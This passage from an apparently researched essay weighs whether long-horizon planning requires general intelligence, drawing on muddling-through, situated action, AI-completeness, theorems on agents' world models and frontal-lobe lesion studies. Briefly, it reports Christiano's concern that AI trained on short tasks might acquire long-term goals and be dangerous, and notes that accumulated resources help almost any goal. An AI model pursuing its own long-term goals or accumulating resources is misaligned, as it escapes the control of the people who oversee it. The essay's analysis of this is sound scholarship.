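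Some of the study's other findings are better evidence for Barak and Edelman. The three traits explained only about a tenth of the extra pay that heads of the largest firms receive, and even less of the differences in how firms performed under different executives. But nearly all of those executives had already been through a demanding selection, and comparisons within such a group tend to understate how much an ability matters. Other studies that Adams and colleagues cite find that individual chief executives do affect how their companies perform, but a test at 18 doesn't measure much of what makes some of them better than others.

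The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought the Swedish scores were the weakest part of the essay. In a comment, he argued that successful executives also need experience and that companies choose them imperfectly. There are also many kinds of cognitive ability, and the people who are best at one are rarely the best at another. AI Impacts suggests that if boards also look for something like charisma, the executives they choose will have lower average intelligence than doctors, even if intelligence matters a great deal in the job.

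Christiano agreed that AI would probably have its greatest advantage in short, well-defined decisions. He disagreed mainly about risk. He thought AI systems trained only on short tasks could still acquire long-term goals, and could be dangerous even if they pursued those goals no better than people do.

### Acting without a detailed plan

The idea that people succeed without much foresight is far older than the essay. In *The science of "muddling" through*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an official in charge of inflation policy. The official could list every value at stake, from full employment to protecting small savings, decide how much each is worth, and compare every possible policy, including abolishing markets altogether. Lindblom thought that officials actually try to keep prices level, consider a few other goals, and compare a handful of policies that differ slightly from the current one.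 They expect to achieve only part of what they want, so they keep repeating the process.

Lindblom recommended muddling through as well as describing it, because he thought nobody knows enough to plan comprehensively. Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, concluded that Lindblom's criticism of comprehensive planning had held up well. He found that muddling through had almost disappeared as a complete strategy, but that its rules of thumb were thriving in many applied fields. People often combined them with optimization, which is usually associated with comprehensive planning. In practice, people seem to combine a little foresight with a lot of trial and error.

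The anthropologist Lucy Suchman made a related argument about everyday action in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987). A canoeist about to run rapids may plan to keep left, pass between two rocks and then turn hard right. Once the canoe is moving, the canoeist responds to the water and abandons the plan if it doesn't fit. Suchman thought the plan was still useful because it put the canoeist in a good position to use skills that the plan didn't describe.

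Mallery had relied on David Chapman's 1985 result on the difficulty of planning. Chapman later looked for ways to act without constructing plans. He and Philip Agre built Pengi, a program that played a video game in which a penguin kicks blocks of ice at bees. Pengi tracked objects by what they were doing at that moment, such as "the bee that is chasing me", and chose each move based on what was visible, without keeping a map of the whole board.

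In *What Are Plans For?* (1990), Agre and Chapman compared a plan to advice that the listener has to interpret, rather than to a computer program that a machine simply executes. "Turn left at the church" helps only someone who can recognize the church, get around roadworks and realize when they have gone too far.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that robots use the world as its own model and keep looking at their surroundings instead of maintaining a detailed description of them. His group's robot Herbert collected empty drinks cans from offices. Its hand closed whenever something came between its fingers, so if a person handed it a can, the robot would carry on as if it had found the can itself. A robot that relied on a stored map would first have had to work out why the can was no longer on the desk.

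This approach works well when mistakes do little harm and the robot can try again within seconds. It would also help with some of the clinic's problems, since an alarm on the refrigerator would make up for not thinking of the caretaker's switch. But nobody can observe a licensing delay before it happens. If the licence takes 22 weeks and the charity waits until month seven to see whether it needs one, the clinic will open about three months late.

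So the foresight a project needs depends less on its total length than on how long its slowest steps take and how hard they are to undo. A ten-year project that allows a correction every week may need less foresight than the nine-month clinic. Brooks's approach also looks less promising for an agent that must pursue any goal someone gives it, because a theorem shows that such an agent must contain a world model.

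### Slow processes and simple rules

In another comment on the essay, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argued that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. In many chaotic systems that stay within fixed bounds, predictions from any starting point drift towards the same long-run averages, so knowledge of the present eventually no longer improves them. But wealth and technology have been growing for a long time and are still far from their physical limits. A planner that gets ahead in either may stay ahead, even if the details of the future are unpredictable.

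Kosoy added that processes in the world run at different speeds, and that the state a fast process settles into can steer a slower one. A planner can therefore decide where the slow processes should go and work back to the fast ones. The charity might start from the reputation it wants with the licence office in ten years, work out what kind of clinics would earn it, and then decide what to do this month.

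Barak replied that the predictable part of the future is usually the part that a simple rule captures, and that noise throws off complicated rules more easily. Kosoy wanted a more rigorous version of this claim before accepting it, but they may both have a point. If a charity invests its reserves at 7% a year, it will have about 7.6 times as much money after thirty years. Planning for that is worthwhile even though nobody can forecast the markets in any particular year. The plan needs only one simple rule, and a far more intelligent planner might well follow the same one.

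There is some evidence that expertise can help with predicting slow processes over periods much longer than five years, at least on some subjects. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) examined forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than non-specialists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting changes to national borders.

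Gaining resources is also a step toward most goals, so it helps even when a planner can't tell what it will need them for. A planner can therefore succeed in the long run with rather little prediction. One with a large early lead in money or technology could be hard to beat even if it isn't especially good at foreseeing what will happen.

### Knowing when to change the plan

Someone who thinks that planning requires general intelligence can accept nearly all of this. If plans fail often, the planner has to keep recovering from surprises, which Soares thought took a generalist. On this view, Lindblom's officials and Suchman's canoeists get by with rough plans because they are intelligent enough to improvise, using their general intelligence during the project instead of before it.

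Lindblom and Suchman can't answer this with their examples, because they are all about people. Pengi and Herbert show that a narrow system can act sensibly without a plan, but their designers decided in advance which features of the situation mattered.

A better example for the third view is an index fund, which buys shares according to a published formula for decades. Most professionally managed funds do worse over periods of fifteen years or more, although skilled people run them and often change their plans. Following the formula requires no foresight and no decisions about when to replan. But the fund depends on other investors, who study companies and so keep share prices roughly sensible, and on courts and regulators that protect its property. Those people do the work that needs general intelligence, much as NASA's engineers did for Remote Agent.

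How well the rejoinder works depends on the kind of surprise. An alarm and a checklist can deal with a warm refrigerator, and a rule such as "if the office hasn't replied in six weeks, phone them" covers many delays. No such list would help much if the town council suddenly banned clinics in that street. A planner that kept recovering from problems like that would be showing something close to general intelligence, even if its written plans were poor.

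If Barak and Edelman are right and most long projects don't demand that kind of recovery, then long-run success doesn't require general intelligence. Nor does it prove general intelligence, because luck and a good starting position can produce the same result. If 1,000 new companies have no foresight at all, and each has an 80% chance of surviving any given year, about 107 of them will still exist after ten years. Someone who interviewed only the founders of those companies could wrongly credit their survival to good planning. Similarly, when an AI agent runs a real business, a profitable year might owe more to a good location than to the agent.

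Long-run success would not require general intelligence either, because a system confined to one domain could keep going for decades with a few sound rules, frequent checks and enough money to survive its mistakes. Such a system would count against the claim that long-horizon planning requires general intelligence only if it also had to plan. An index fund that follows one formula for forty years doesn't refute that claim, because it lasts without planning.

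## What a planner for any goal must know

An index fund can follow one formula for decades because its goal never changes, but a planner that must pursue any goal it is given can't rely on a fixed formula. Two lines of formal work try to establish what such a planner would need. One tries to make "AI-complete" a property that can be proved mathematically, and has made little progress. The other has produced theorems about what an agent must know about its environment if it can reach many different goals there.

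### Making "AI-complete" precise

A proof that planning is AI-complete needs a definition of the problems that require intelligence. Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, approached this by adding a person, called a *human oracle*, to the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine can send questions to this person while it runs its program. The difficulty of a problem then has two parts, the person's work and the machine's. Reading printed text takes a fixed amount of human help however long the text is, presumably because somebody has to identify each letter shape only once. A Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in written conversation, takes more human help with every sentence.

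Yampolskiy used the same idea to define an AI-complete problem by two conditions:

1. A human oracle can solve it.
2. A fast procedure can convert any other problem that a human oracle can solve into this one.

"Fast" means the conversion time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. The oracle is more capable than any real person, because it can do anything that at least one human mind can do.

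The Turing test meets both conditions. A judge can ask the test-taker any question that some person could answer, without converting it first, and the reply is the solution. Chess fails the second condition because a board position holds too little information to represent, for example, a question about tax law. Programming meets the second condition but not the first, since clients can ask for programs that no human knows how to write. Yampolskiy called such problems *AI-hard*. He gave no conversion for commonsense planning or foreign policy, so it remained a conjecture that they meet the second condition.

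John McCarthy, who had proposed the program that plans a trip to the airport, discussed the term "AI-complete" on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. In *AI-completeness* (2007), he thought the notion worthwhile "even though no-one has proved anything to be AI complete". Yampolskiy proved five years later that the Turing test is AI-complete, but the proof follows almost directly from the definitions, because the oracle gives the human answers that the test requires.

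Chow (2007), in *AI-completeness*, suggested another definition in the same discussion. A problem is AI-complete if the *methods* that produced a solver for it would also produce solvers for every other problem that needs intelligence, though the solver itself may be useless for those problems. Tic-tac-toe is not AI-complete by this definition, because knowing how to build a perfect player doesn't help anyone build a good mathematician. The definition is close to the sufficiency claim about planning, which also concerns what an engineer would get by solving one problem.

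The two definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same system. AlphaZero's Go network plays only Go, so by Yampolskiy's definition it is no evidence that Go is AI-complete. By Chow's definition the case is less clear, because today's much more general models are also built with neural networks and reinforcement learning. Chow expected that Go would turn out not to be AI-complete.

Three days later, Chow suggested that only the tasks at which people excel in groups over many years might be AI-complete, since great novels and original mathematics take years while a game of Go takes hours. This is an early version of the claim about long horizons, but Chow didn't fully believe it, because he thought translating poetry might plausibly be AI-complete too, and that takes about as long as a game of Go.

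### The missing reduction

Suppose a planner accepts any goal written in English. A person can then convert a question into a goal: "Put the right answer to the following question on this page by Friday." Writing the goal takes only a few seconds longer than writing the question, and if the planner achieves it, the person can read the answer off the page. So a planner that reliably achieves any goal within human reach can answer any question that people can answer, and Yampolskiy's second condition holds.

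The first condition holds only if the goals are limited to those that some person could achieve. Planning for any of these goals would be AI-complete. Planning for any goal at all is AI-hard, in the same way as programming, because nobody knows how to achieve some goals, such as reversing ageing by next spring.

Posing a question as a goal doesn't work for a planner with one fixed goal. If the planner only opens clinics, a request for an answer about tax law by Friday has no effect on it. It can be very good at opening clinics without being able to answer arbitrary questions, because real landlords ask about deposits and opening hours. It would have to answer almost anything only if it also had to succeed in towns where a landlord might refuse to sign until the tenant translates a poem, or a licence form might ask for the proof of a theorem.

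The conversion also doesn't need a long horizon, since the deadline was Friday. All the breadth comes from the words "any goal", and a planner that could look only a week ahead would pass. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the argument to show that *long* plans need general intelligence.

The planner might also hire someone. It could pay a mathematician to write the answer on the page. The conversion would still work, because it depends only on what is on the page, but most of the intelligence would be hers. The clinic example has the same loophole. A program that pays a contractor to open a clinic within nine months may succeed without having any model of leases or nurses.

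Software that plans in roughly this way existed before the current generation of AI. *Investigation of Human-Computer Task Markets* (Shahaf and Horvitz, 2009) describes a prototype, Lingua Mechanica, that plans translations among several languages. A machine translation program produces a rough version, and the planner then recruits people to improve it, based on what they can do, when they are free and what they charge. The planner can get a good translation from Portuguese without being able to translate the language itself.

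One response is to count the human share of the work, as Shahaf and Amir's two-part measure does. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses similar mathematics to distinguish AI systems that a person only monitors, systems in which a person acts once at the end, and systems in which person and machine go back and forth. By that standard, a planner that forwards the question to one mathematician and copies out her reply contributes very little. A planner that splits the question among five specialists, compares their answers and asks follow-up questions uses more human help but also does more itself.

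Another response is to forbid hiring, but that removes part of what makes the world open. People who run large projects get most things done through others, and nobody takes this as a sign that they can't plan.

Hiring weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. To hire well for any question, the planner has to recognize what kind of question it is, find someone competent, and tell a good answer from a confident wrong one. That takes wide knowledge, though much shallower knowledge than answering the questions would. A planner that hires also depends on having intelligent people to hire, so its success would be evidence of general intelligence in the planner and its contractors together, much as with Drexler's collection of services.

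### What an agent's choices reveal

The conversion uses only the planner's outputs. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) examines what must be inside the planner, and specifically whether an agent could become good at reaching many goals without learning how its surroundings work, as Brooks had hoped.

Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. For each state and action, there is a fixed probability P of ending up in each possible next state. The agent always sees which state it is in, and it can get from any state to any other.

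The simplest goal is to reach a particular state, either at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and the number of sub-goals in it is the *goal depth*, n. A goal can also include alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot has to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

The agent is a rule that takes a goal and everything that has happened so far, and returns an action. Its failure rate, δ, limits how far it may fall short of the best possible agent:

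P(agent achieves goal) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent achieves goal)

This has to hold for every goal of depth n or less. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent has to succeed at least 54% of the time. The theorem applies regardless of how the agent works inside or how it was trained.

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet. Suppose the agent can phone the licence office, where a clerk answers 30% of the time, and an observer wants to know whether the agent has learned this number. The agent has to press a red or a blue button and then make ten calls. If it pressed red, it achieves the goal if the clerk answers at most r times, and if it pressed blue, it achieves the goal if the clerk answers more than r times. Making the calls takes no skill, so only the choice of button affects the agent's chance of success.

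Red wins about 38% of the time when r is 2 and about 65% when r is 3, so a good agent presses blue at 2 and red at 3. The observer raises r from zero and notes where the agent switches. If a perfect agent switches at 3, the chance of an answer must be between about 26% and 35%. The observer can repeat this for every state, action and outcome to build a complete table of the environment's probabilities from the agent's first choices alone. An agent that chooses this well must therefore contain that information.

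More calls make the goal deeper and the estimate more precise. Failures blur it, because an imperfect agent may switch slightly too early or too late. If P̂ is the observer's estimate, the theorem states that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

| True probability P | Failure rate δ | Goal depth n | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 11 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.07 |
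| 0.5 | 0.9 | 1,001 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 101 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1,001 | 0.005 |

At a depth of 11 sub-goals, an agent could estimate an even chance as anything from about 26% to 74%. At a depth of 101, its estimate must be within about seven percentage points. In the third row, an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals a thousand sub-goals deep must still have a fairly accurate model. Frequent failure on long tasks therefore doesn't prove that an agent lacks a model of its surroundings.

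The error bound is less useful for rare events. For an event with a probability of 1%, the possible error at depth 101 is larger than the probability, so the agent may act as though the event never happens. The bound drops below 1% only at a depth of about 221. If one landlord in a hundred goes bankrupt during a lease, a planner could be competent at quite deep goals without having learned this. That is a problem for long projects, because a single rare event can ruin them.

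### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for *myopic* agents, which have to reach their goal immediately after their first action. Such an agent may choose perfectly and still reveal nothing about the probabilities. Suppose it wants a reply from the licence office at the next step and can either phone or write. It should phone if phoning works 60% of the time and writing 20%, and also if the figures are 6% and 2%, so it needs to know which action is better but not how well either works.

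This distinguishes the theorem from the *good regulator theorem* of 1970, which supposedly showed that anything able to control a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues argue that the older theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, the best controller always responds to the same state in the same way. A controller that takes the same action in every state meets this condition, but few people would call it a model of anything.

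The myopic theorem gives some support to the view that long-run success depends little on planning power. A system that is corrected at every step and judged only on the next one can manage without a world model. The main theorem applies once the system has to carry out sequences of several steps for many different goals.

To test how much the assumptions matter, Richens and colleagues randomly generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on records of random movement, and agents with longer records became competent at deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them. The observer's method still recovered the probabilities with a small average error, which shrank as agents became competent at deeper goals, at about the rate the theorem predicts. The agents' average performance seems to have been enough for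 the method to work. But the environment was far smaller than even a board game, and the observer could set the agents any goal.

An agent also may not use the table that an observer can extract from its choices. Richens and colleagues said they had proved that the model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent plans with it. A clinic planner's choices might contain everything needed to predict what the licence office will do, yet the planner might be unable to answer a simple question about the office's delays. On the breadth reading, knowledge that the planner can't apply to other tasks contributes little to general intelligence.

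### Randomness and hidden facts

Real agents often act partly at random and rarely see their whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases.

A randomizing agent can hedge by pressing each button half the time. It then gets at least half of the best possible success rate whatever the probabilities are, and its choices reveal nothing about them. The extension therefore requires a failure rate below one half. The estimate is also less precise. With δ at 0.1, an even chance and a depth of 201, the error could reach about 0.08, compared with 0.05 for an agent that never randomizes. Cifuentes also showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough to recover the model from an agent that doesn't randomize, so the agent can be less versatile than the original theorem required.

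The extension to hidden facts is weaker than it sounds, because the proof's goals refer to the true states and set no time limit. It holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. After pressing a button, the agent can wander at random until it has happened to make all its attempts, and it may achieve the goal without ever noticing. It only has to bet correctly at the start, when it chooses which button to press. Cifuentes pointed out that the result might fail if slow success counted for less.

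The result also fails if the goals refer to what the agent can observe. A charity might ask its planner to keep the temperature log between 2 and 8 °C rather than to keep the vaccine effective. The planner then needs to know only what affects the log. If the sensor sits in the coldest corner of the refrigerator, the planner could meet this goal perfectly while the doses near the door spoil. People usually judge a planner by what they can observe, so this limit probably applies to most real projects.

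In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) handled the same difficulties by another route and replaced the failure rate on every goal with an average. The argument again starts from a bet. Suppose red wins 80% of the time and the agent presses red four times out of five. It succeeds 68% of the time instead of the 80% it could have had by always pressing red, a loss of 15%. An agent whose average loss is small can't often press the wrong button when the odds are this lopsided, so its choices must track the odds. This helps explain why Richens and colleagues could recover a good model from agents that failed at some goals.

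Nayebi proved that when facts are hidden, a successful agent's memory must distinguish any two histories that lead to clearly different predictions on the tests. Suppose the planner has received a message about the caretaker and the corridor lights in one version of the clinic story but not in the other. The chance that the refrigerator stays cold over a weekend differs between the two versions, so a planner that does well on tests about the refrigerator must remember the message in some form. It can forget the message if no test depends on it, because, as Nayebi notes, no such theorem can make an agent distinguish situations "that are never tested by the goals".

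### Knowledge in pieces

The original theorem assumes one failure rate for all goals up to a certain depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any failure rate below 100%, an imperfect agent will do worse on some deep enough goal, at least if it chooses its actions from the current state and the goal alone. Intuitively, this is because small shortfalls compound. An agent that is 99% as likely as the best one to achieve a certain sub-goal will be about 5% as likely to achieve it 300 times in a row.

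So Lu and colleagues examined each transition (a combination of state, action and next state) separately instead of seeking a single guarantee. For each one, they designed goals whose difficulty depends only on that transition's probability. If the agent does well on those goals, they certify that its behaviour closely matches the true probability. For a transition with probability 0.5, δ = 0.1 and depth 101, the error is at most about 0.04, roughly half of what the earlier theorem allows. They guarantee nothing for transitions without a certificate, where an observer can often explain the agent's behaviour with a wrong model of the world.

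The researchers tested this in a maze with 625 positions. The agent planned its routes with a model learned from limited experience, which covered some parts of the maze much better than others. When a key and a door were in places with certificates, the agent fetched the key and unlocked the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck going in circles when the objects were a pen and some paper in places without certificates.

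This picture supports the view that planning skill can be narrow. The agent completed a multi-step plan while knowing only the part of the maze the plan depended on. Most long projects probably have a few steps like the key and the door, and a planner could get those right while being badly wrong about everything else. However, the agent's success depended on where the researchers placed the objects. In the open world, a planner's next plan may depend on things it doesn't know.

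The certificates also have a practical weakness. To issue one, the examiner needs the true probability or a very good estimate of it. That is easy to get in a simulated maze, but for the clinic the examiner would already have to know things like how often the licence office loses applications and how often landlords break promises.

### Surroundings that change

All these results let the goals vary while the environment stays the same. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had published a related theorem in 2024 about the opposite case, in which the environment changes. They showed that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model, which is a model of what causes what.

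Richens and colleagues compared the two theorems and concluded that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose the refrigerator has a temperature display and an alarm lamp that always change together. A planner that knows exactly how likely each of its actions is to change both can achieve any goal involving them, without knowing whether the display triggers the lamp or the lamp's circuit drives the display. The planner would need to know this if somebody replaced the display.

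The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal knowledge: which things tend to occur together, what an action would bring about, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Nayebi showed that competence at many goals in one environment brings an agent to the second level but generally no further. For example, if phoning the licence office and emailing it each get a reply half the time, a planner can know both figures exactly and still not know whether an email would have worked on the day its phone call failed. The office may have been closed, in which case an email would have failed too, or the clerk may have been ignoring the phone but answering email.

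That third kind of knowledge helps a planner learn from mistakes, which is a large part of how long projects succeed. None of the theorems about goals implies that a planner has this knowledge.

The result about changing environments comes closest to supporting the claim that planning requires general intelligence. The best reason to expect a planner to have broad knowledge was that the next clinic can fail for an unfamiliar reason, and this theorem links success in changed surroundings to deeper understanding. But that understanding only has to cover the changes the agent can handle. A planner that copes with every kind of landlord, licence office and refrigerator would need a causal model of them, but could still know nothing about film festivals.

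### What each side can take from the theorems

Researchers sometimes read the 2025 theorem very broadly. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on building world models in language for AI agents, cites it as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. That is fair if "general-purpose" means able to pursue many goals in one environment. But the theorem applies equally well to an agent in a world with 20 states, which would have an excellent model of that world and know nothing else.

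A model also doesn't have to cover everything in the agent's surroundings, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes. In the theorems, too, how much of the world a planner must know depends on which goals it can reach, and how precisely it must know it depends on how deep those goals are. A longer horizon therefore requires more accurate knowledge, but not much broader knowledge.

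The theorems still give some support to the view that planning requires general intelligence. A planner that could achieve any goal in the clinic's town would have to predict how the landlord, the caretaker, the town council and the people who write the licence office's forms respond to what it does, because they are all part of its environment. That ability is a large part of what most people mean by general intelligence. The theorems also rule out producing such a planner by training reflexes alone.

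A planner that can achieve any goal in a whole town is already very general, though, so the theorem assumes most of its conclusion. It does show that general competence must come with general knowledge, but the main dispute is about planners that can do *one* long and difficult thing in the open world. The theorems need a family of goals that together test many different aspects of the environment, and opening clinics may not provide such a family.

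Richens and colleagues suggest that training on fairly simple families of tasks might be enough for an agent to learn an accurate world model, since their proof uses only a small set of either-or goals for each transition. With that model, the agent could in principle work out how to do any other task in the same environment, provided its planning method was good enough to use it. This is a version of the sufficiency claim, limited to one environment.

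The assumptions also leave out some of what makes long plans hard. In all these environments, the agent can get from any state back to any other, so no mistake is permanent. The clinic can't restore a spoiled batch of vaccine, or get its premises back within a week of the landlord letting them to someone else. The theorem doesn't cover goals with deadlines, such as "within nine months", because each sub-goal must be reached either at the very next step or at any time. Foresight matters most to the clinic when steps are irreversible or deadlines apply. These conditions probably make the planner's task harder, but nobody has yet shown that they require it to know about more subjects.

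Finally, the theorems describe agents that already have the competence in question. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that agents based on current language models have only fragments of a world model, spread across their prompts, weights, stored documents, tools and control software, where they are hard to inspect or update. Such an agent may do very well on some long tasks and fail oddly on others. Lu and colleagues' maze suggests the same pattern. Because of this unevenness, success on one project is weak evidence of success on the next unless both depend on the same pieces of knowledge.

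## Whether planning and general intelligence come apart in people and animals

Evidence from people and animals can show which abilities occur together in practice, which theorems about ideal agents can't. If planning and general intelligence were the same thing, an injury that destroyed one would destroy the other, people who were good at one would be good at both, and no animal would plan well for one kind of task and be helpless at others.

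### An accountant who could no longer run his life

A careful and responsible accountant, known to researchers as EVR, had a brain tumour removed when he was 35. The operation damaged both sides of his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published his case in 1985, and *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) summarizes it. EVR lost his job because he had become unreliable and disorganized. He started an ill-advised business that went bankrupt, his long marriage ended, and he eventually had to move in with his parents. Yet he scored normally or better on nearly all the standard tests of language, intelligence, attention and self-control.

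EVR closely resembles the imaginary person who never gets past the third week of any project. If EVR was still generally intelligent, then long-horizon planning and general intelligence are not the same thing, though such planning could still require general intelligence.

It is less clear that EVR lost the ability to plan. When Damasio and Jeffrey Saver later gave him social problems in the laboratory, he could list possible actions and their likely consequences, but he then said he still wouldn't know what to do. Other patients with similar damage have trouble earlier in the process. Schneider and Koenigs describe experiments in which such patients had difficulty drawing up a workable savings plan and, in an apartment search, produced fewer feasible solutions than healthy people despite taking longer.

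These patients also have trouble judging what outcomes are worth to them. They may prefer X to Y and Y to Z but not X to Z, and they keep choosing foods they have already had their fill of. They also discount delayed rewards more steeply than other people. A clinic planner with this problem might predict the landlord's behaviour perfectly and still drop the lease in week six because a different building had started to look nicer. So a long plan can fail because the planner doesn't value the goal consistently, even if its world model is sound.

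### Errands in a shopping street

In a standard test, the examiner sets each problem and says when to start and stop. As *Developing and Validating a Big-Store Multiple Errands Test* points out, people taking such tests rarely have to organize their own behaviour for more than a few minutes. In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man*, Shallice and Burgess (1991) devised two tests that require people to do so for longer, and gave them to three people with head injuries.

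In the multiple errands test, each person went to a shopping street with a list of tasks. They had to do six simple jobs, such as buying a brown loaf, and be at a certain place after 15 minutes. They also had to find out four facts, such as the price of a pound of tomatoes and the coldest place in Britain the day before. The rules included spending as little as possible and entering shops only to buy something. The other test, held indoors, required each person to divide 15 minutes among six easy tasks.

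All three patients scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on other tests of frontal lobe function. But they had severe difficulty with both new tests, and typically spent too long on one task. Shallice and Burgess ruled out ordinary memory problems and lack of motivation as explanations. They thought the patients formed intentions normally but couldn't bring them back to mind later unless something in front of them reminded them. The clinic planner needed to remember without a reminder in month seven, when nothing about the socket pointed to the caretaker's habits.

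Tranel and colleagues (2007), in *Impaired behavior on real-world tasks following damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, repeated the errands test in an American shopping mall. They tested nine patients with damage in the same region as EVR, eight with damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex, 17 with damage further back, and 20 people with no brain damage. IQ didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the patients with damage like EVR's attempted fewer errands than the healthy group and made more errors. They also made more errors than the patients with damage further back, though the comparison with the other prefrontal patients was inconclusive. On the indoor test, they attempted an average of 3.7 of the six tasks, against 4.9 for healthy people, a difference that could have been due to chance.

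### Whether the patients' intelligence was really intact

Whether these patients had kept their general intelligence depends on how researchers measure it. Most clinicians use the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, which includes tests of vocabulary and general knowledge, and frontal damage often doesn't impair these. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems that require little prior knowledge, such as working out which shape comes next in a series. It predicts performance on other mental tests especially well. *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Duncan, Burgess and Emslie, 1995) found that patients with superior Wechsler IQs scored 20 to 60 points lower on tests of fluid intelligence. Someone with a Wechsler IQ of 130 might therefore have a fluid IQ of 90, and it would not be surprising that this person could no longer manage a complicated life.

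This is a serious objection to the early cases. It also applies to a later study by Alderman, Burgess and colleagues (2003), *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test*, which measured IQ with a Wechsler scale. The study found that neurological patients did worse on the test than healthy people, even after allowing for IQ.

In *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (2010), Roca, Parr and colleagues examined how much fluid intelligence explains the trouble patients have with executive tasks after frontal lobe damage. They tested 44 patients, whose fluid IQ averaged 91, compared with 104 for healthy people of similar age and background. In one classic test, participants sort cards by colour, shape or number and have to notice when the rule changes. The patients made more errors than the healthy people, but the difference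 disappeared when the researchers compared people with the same fluid intelligence.

On the Hotel Task, by contrast, the gap between patients and healthy people remained after the adjustment for fluid intelligence. Participants have 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as sorting coins and proofreading, but not enough time to finish any of them. They should spend about three minutes on each and remember to press a button at two set times. In a smaller group of 21 patients, the time spent on the five jobs differed from the ideal by a total of 585 seconds on average, against 319 seconds for healthy people. Gaps also remained in explaining proverbs and in noticing when a character in a story had accidentally said something hurtful.

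Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2021), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, got a similar result with a nine-minute version and 32 patients whose brain damage varied widely in location. The patients were 335 seconds from the ideal and the healthy group 158, a gap of 177 seconds. Their figures imply that lower fluid intelligence accounts for about 42 of those seconds, or roughly a quarter. An imperfect measure of fluid intelligence would make this share look somewhat too small, but probably not by enough to explain the rest of the gap.

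Researchers disagree about some tests. Roca and colleagues found that fluid intelligence explained patients' difficulty in listing words that begin with a given letter, but *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that a deficit in verbal fluency remained after controlling for fluid intelligence. The finding about open-ended tasks has held up better, and it suggests that planning can decline much more than general intelligence.

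Smith and colleagues also looked for a part of the brain responsible for these tasks and didn't find one. The worst-affected patients had damage in scattered places, and difficulty with one open-ended task was mostly a poor predictor of difficulty with another. They concluded that such tasks combine so many mental processes that damage almost anywhere can disrupt them.

This supports the requirement claim, because it suggests that even a short open-ended task draws on much of the mind. It also helps explain how someone with a good IQ can plan so badly. Intelligence tests add up many abilities, so a severe loss in one may lower the score only slightly, but it can still make a plan fail. Suppose a person has ten equally strong abilities and one falls to a fifth of its normal level. The average of the ten drops by only 8%. But if a plan needs all ten and its chance of success is proportional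 to each, that chance drops by 80%.

A simple outside prompt may also be enough to supply the missing ability. In an earlier study that Smith and colleagues cite, patients did better on the Hotel Task when an occasional sound interrupted them and reminded them of the overall goal. If such a reminder improves a person's planning, that person has probably not lost anything as broad as general intelligence. However, the Hotel Task lasts only a few minutes, and only life histories such as EVR's cover the years that long-horizon planning can take.

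### Mayors of a simulated town

Psychologists have also studied planning in healthy people, using computer simulations that run for years of simulated time. The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues published the best-known early study in 1983. Each of its 48 students played the mayor of Lohhausen, an imaginary town of about 3,700 people with a municipal watch factory. Their task was to look after the town's well-being, and they had almost dictatorial powers. They governed for ten simulated years, over eight sessions of about two hours each, by asking the experimenter questions and giving orders.

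Some towns prospered and others collapsed. Successful mayors tended to ask why things happened, test their guesses, and stay with a problem until they had dealt with it. Less successful ones jumped between problems or retreated into small ones they could manage, such as working out how far the average pensioner had to walk to a telephone. The mayors' intelligence test scores seemed unrelated to their success.

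Some researchers took such results as evidence of a separate ability. According to *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, they called it "operative intelligence" and dismissed what the usual tests measured as "test intelligence". They argued that those tests contain simple problems that don't change and provide all the relevant information, unlike most problems in life. But they didn't show that different simulations measured the same ability, or that people who ran a simulated town well were any better at real tasks.

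Measurement error can also produce a correlation near zero when two abilities are closely related. The correlation that researchers observe is roughly

r_observed = r_true · √(reliability of test A · reliability of test B)

where reliability runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measurement. An intelligence test has dozens of questions, so a lucky guess on one hardly matters, and its reliability may be 0.9. A mayor gets one town. If the factory fails in year two because of an unlucky decision, the next eight years go badly as well, so the final result may have a reliability of only 0.3. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as about 0.26. With 48 people, researchers can't reliably distinguish anything below about 0.28 from zero.

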